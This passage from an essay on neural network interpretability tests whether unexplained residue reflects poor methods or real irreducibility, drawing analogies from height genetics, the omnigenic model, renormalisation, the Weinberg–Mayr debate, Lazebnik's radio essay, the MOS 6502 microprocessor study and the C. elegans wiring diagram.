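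Wainschtein and colleagues list several possible sources of the remainder, including even rarer variants, large rearrangements of DNA, and the roughly 8% of the genome missing from their reference sequence. Interactions between genes could also have inflated the estimates from relatives. The geneticist Sasha Gusev argues in The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* that much of the original gap never existed. Methods that use chance genetic differences within families give an average heritability of about 30% across the traits studied, while twin studies of similar traits give 50% to 60%. Gusev concludes that twin studies counted some effects of shared environments as genetic. Others disagree, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* describes how rival camps interpret the 88% figure.

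If Gusev is right, some of the residue existed only because researchers had overestimated the total they were trying to explain. Noise in a network's activations could similarly inflate a sparse autoencoder's error. The critics' fourth premise, that better methods will not shrink the residue enough, would have been wrong about the variance in genetics, although it would have looked convincing to a geneticist in 2010, when 180 variants explained a tenth of that variance. But explaining the next 30 percentage points took 30 times as many people and almost 12,000 more variants.

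### Nearly every gene contributes a little

Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017), in *An expanded view of complex traits*, pointed out that the genetic variants behind a trait are spread across most of the genome, including near many genes with no obvious connection to the trait, rather than clustered in a few biological pathways as one might expect. They proposed the omnigenic model, in which a modest number of core genes affect the trait directly and nearly every other gene active in the relevant cells affects it slightly. In this model, the other genes have an effect because gene regulatory networks are so interconnected that a change in one gene eventually reaches the core genes. Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019), in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*, turned this into a formal model.

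The core genes could then explain very little of the variance. Suppose variants in ten core genes each account for 0.5% of the variance, and variants in 10,000 other genes each account for 0.006%. Together, the core genes account for 5% and the others for 60%. A biologist who understood all ten core genes would know how the trait works but could explain only a thirteenth of its heritability.

The omnigenic model resembles both the critics' first premise about neural networks and the legible core and long tail that Neel Nanda's team describe. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* found this combination even in simple traits such as blood urate levels, where there are recognisable core genes alongside thousands of small effects. Boyle and colleagues wrote in *Omnigenic Model* (2017), a reply to critics of the model, that biologists can no longer expect every variant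 that affects disease risk to have a straightforward mechanistic effect on the disease.

"Nearly every gene" may be too strong for height, because the 12,111 variants lie in segments that cover about 21% of the genome and are densest near genes relevant to growth. Yengo and colleagues also found that identifying the relevant pathways takes smaller studies than identifying the particular genes and variants. Researchers can therefore reach a higher-level account while most of the individual parts remain unknown.

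### Variance without mechanisms

Explaining 40% of the variance is different from understanding how 40% of growth works. The variants these studies find are often only markers that people tend to inherit along with the variants that have the effect. *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* (Hawkes, Wright and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have not identified the responsible variant or gene at most of the locations found so far.

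Rare variants with large effects can help explain the residue. Hawkes and colleagues found that one such variant, an insertion in a gene for a regulatory molecule, changes height by nearly 4 centimetres per copy. They also report that 97% of the rare variants they confirmed lie within 100,000 DNA letters of a known common variant. Such neighbourhoods cover about 44% of the genome, so many rare variants would fall in them by chance, but the overlap still suggests that the rare and common variants involve many of the same genes.

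Markers can also predict less well outside the population in which researchers found them. The 12,111 variants explain 40% of the variance in people of European ancestry but only about 10% to 20% in people of other ancestries. The variants' effects are similar across ancestries, and Yengo and colleagues think the drop is probably due to differences in how common the variants are and which other variants people inherit with them. A dictionary of directions that reconstructs a network's activations on ordinary text could fail on unusual text for a similar reason, if its directions only correlate with the ones the network uses.

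*Beyond Mendel* observes that mutations are good at revealing which genes a trait depends on, but that this approach greatly oversimplifies how people come to differ. A gene that every skeleton needs explains none of the variance in height if everyone has the same version. Likewise, ablating a component can show that a network needs it without showing that it helps explain why the network gives one answer rather than another.

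### When microscopic detail drops out

Near its critical point, where the difference between liquid and vapour disappears, water has little in common with a magnet that is about to lose its magnetism. Yet as the temperature $T$ rises towards the critical temperature $T_c$, the difference in density between liquid and vapour shrinks in proportion to

$$(T_c - T)^{\beta}, \qquad \beta \approx 0.33$$

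and the magnetisation of certain magnets shrinks with the same exponent. Physicists call this universality. A longer list of facts about water molecules would not explain it, since magnets contain no water.

Kenneth Wilson explained universality in the early 1970s with the theory of renormalisation. The method is to replace each group of neighbouring parts with one larger part, work out how the larger parts behave, and repeat. Adding up random numbers shows why details disappear. Suppose we draw many independent numbers from the same distribution, with an average of zero, and repeatedly combine them in pairs by adding the two and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$. Each round leaves the variance unchanged but reduces the skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution is, by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. After 20 rounds, each result combines about a million of the original numbers, and the skewness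 is 1,024 times smaller. Other details of the distribution's shape fade even faster. By the central limit theorem, only the average and the variance matter in the end.

Grouping can also produce a sharp transition. Imagine a sheet of points on a triangular grid, each of which conducts electricity with probability $p$. Group the points in threes, and count a group as conducting if at least two of its points conduct. The probability for a group is then

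$$p' = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

Starting from 0.45, repeated grouping gives 0.425, then 0.389, and eventually 0, so current cannot cross a large sheet. Starting from 0.55 gives 0.575, then 0.611, and eventually 1. Between 0 and 1, only 0.5 stays unchanged, and it is the exact threshold for this grid. The rule is an approximation, but it also predicts that the typical size of connected clusters grows near the threshold with an exponent of about 1.35, close to the exact value of 4/3. On a square grid the threshold is about 0.593, but simulations give the same exponent. Some microscopic details therefore still matter, and renormalisation helps to identify them.

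This is the best precedent for the advice to study higher-level patterns. But physicists reached the higher level by starting from the parts and deriving that most of their properties make no difference. No one has derived this for the details of a trained language model, whose weights are not interchangeable. If one of the million random numbers in the example were typically a thousand times larger than the others, it would account for half the variance of the total, and its details would still affect the result.

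McKenzie recommends looking for an intermediate scale at which new, weakly interacting entities appear. This advice does not specify whether the entities in a neural network will be neurons, features, circuits or something nobody has defined yet.

### Weinberg and Mayr

The physicist Steven Weinberg and the biologist Ernst Mayr argued over such cases in the journal *Nature* in the late 1980s. Weinberg held that all explanations lead downwards, so anyone who keeps asking why a biological principle holds will arrive at chemistry and then at physics. Mayr replied that physicists were treating three separate claims as one. He accepted that living things consist of the same matter as everything else, thought it was often false that knowing the parts explains the whole, and rejected the claim that the theories of biology follow from those of physics.

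Weinberg and Mayr disagreed less than it seemed. Weinberg later separated "grand" reductionism, the view that nature is as it is because of simple universal laws, from "petty" reductionism, the view that things behave as they do because of their parts. He did not think petty reductionism was worth defending fiercely. Weinberg's main claim carries over easily to neural networks, since nobody doubts that a network's outputs follow from its weights and input. The dispute about interpretability concerns Mayr's second claim, and Weinberg's arrows of explanation do not settle it. McKenzie also describes a compromise by the physicist Andrew Steane, who draws arrows in both directions. Steane holds that the lower level makes the higher one physically possible, and that the higher level supplies the framework in which its structures make sense.

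The virologist Marc Van Regenmortel argued in 2004 that molecular biology had reached the limits of reductionism. One of his main reasons was that knocking out a supposedly essential gene in mice often has no visible effect or an unexpected one, because other genes compensate or the gene does several jobs. This is good evidence against studying parts one at a time, but weaker evidence against explaining a whole by its parts and their interactions, as the operators of the lac operon show.

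### Repairing a radio

Residue might come from poor methods, and researchers can check this by testing the methods on something people already understand. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik imagined such a test in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), a satirical essay about a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components. Lazebnik's biologists sort the components by shape and colour, then remove them one at a time from working radios. One researcher finds that the music depends on a long metal rod, the antenna, and names it the Most Important Component. Another finds a graphite object that works without the rod and names it the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which of the two the radio needs.

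This catalogue helps if a component has visibly burnt out, but not if several components are out of tune, because neither their appearance nor their connections reveal the problem. Yet an ordinary repairman could fix the radio. Lazebnik attributes the difference to language, since engineers use standard diagrams that give the value of every component and let them calculate what the circuit should do.

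In Lazebnik's view, exact calculation also makes residue useful. When biochemists' measurement of a reaction differed from the value they had calculated, the discrepancy pointed to a missing step and led them to a new enzyme. Error nodes in attribution graphs could play a similar part. So far they show where something is missing, but seldom what to look for.

### Games on a microchip

Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a real test of this kind in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, while it started up three video games. They knew how all 3,510 of its transistors were connected and could record from or remove any of them.

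| Method | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Groups with similar roles, such as storing a value | How the groups work together to compute |
| Removing one transistor at a time | 385 transistors that only some of the games needed | These perform general operations and are not specific to a game |
| Comparing activity with the brightness of the screen | Some transistors that seemed tuned to brightness | The five examined were not directly related to it |
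| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity predicts another's | The registers, which store values, affect the accumulator, which holds results | In one game, that the accumulator also affects the registers |
| Summarising all activity with six patterns | The clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | How the processor carries out instructions |

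Jonas and Kording also found that most pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated. But assuming that the transistors were independent gave very poor predictions of the joint activity of 64 of them. So a system can be strongly organised overall even when the relationships between pairs are weak, as in exclusive-or.

Engineers can explain this chip completely, from individual transistors through adders and registers to the instructions it carries out. Six methods failed to find that explanation, but their failure was no evidence that the chip was irreducible. For the same reason, the disappointing record of interpretability tools only weakly supports the critics' fourth premise. The results should also worry interpretability researchers, because several of the methods returned plausible findings that would have been easy to publish if nobody had known the right answer.

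Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single calculation, since starting a game involves many operations at once. Researchers who study circuits in language models usually isolate one task and compare prompts that differ in a single respect.

### A worm with a complete wiring diagram

In 1986, John White and colleagues published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. The diagram helped Martin Chalfie and colleagues explain how the worm backs away from a touch, and they tested the explanation by destroying individual neurons with a laser. But the diagram has not been enough to explain the worm's behaviour in general.

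The worm's wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. It also omits chemical signals that travel between neurons that aren't directly connected. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time and measured how others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses differed from what models based on the wiring predicted, and experiments with mutant worms showed that signals outside the wiring accounted for part of this residue.

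### What researchers can do with a network

Interpretability researchers often reply that they have advantages biologists lack. In a 2021 note comparing interpretability with neuroscience, Chris Olah pointed out that researchers can record every neuron on as many inputs as they like, and that they know the strength of every connection as well as the wiring. They can change any part without damaging its neighbours, and different teams can study exactly the same network. Kästner and Crook make similar replies, as does Potts.

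These differences matter most for the worm and for height. A network's weights include the signs and strengths missing from the worm's diagram, and no signal can bypass them. Researchers can also separate causes from markers by changing one activation in a network and repeating the run with everything else identical, whereas geneticists cannot rerun a person's childhood with one variant changed.

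The microchip is a harder case for this reply. The methods failed even though the simulated chip was deterministic and completely accessible. Its parts were all of one type, and it had far fewer of them than even a small language model. Jonas and Kording remark that the right guess about the chip's structure would be reasonably easy to test. Engineers know to look for an adder because people designed the chip to have one. Nobody designed the mechanisms in a trained network, so researchers have to come up with the guesses as well as test them.
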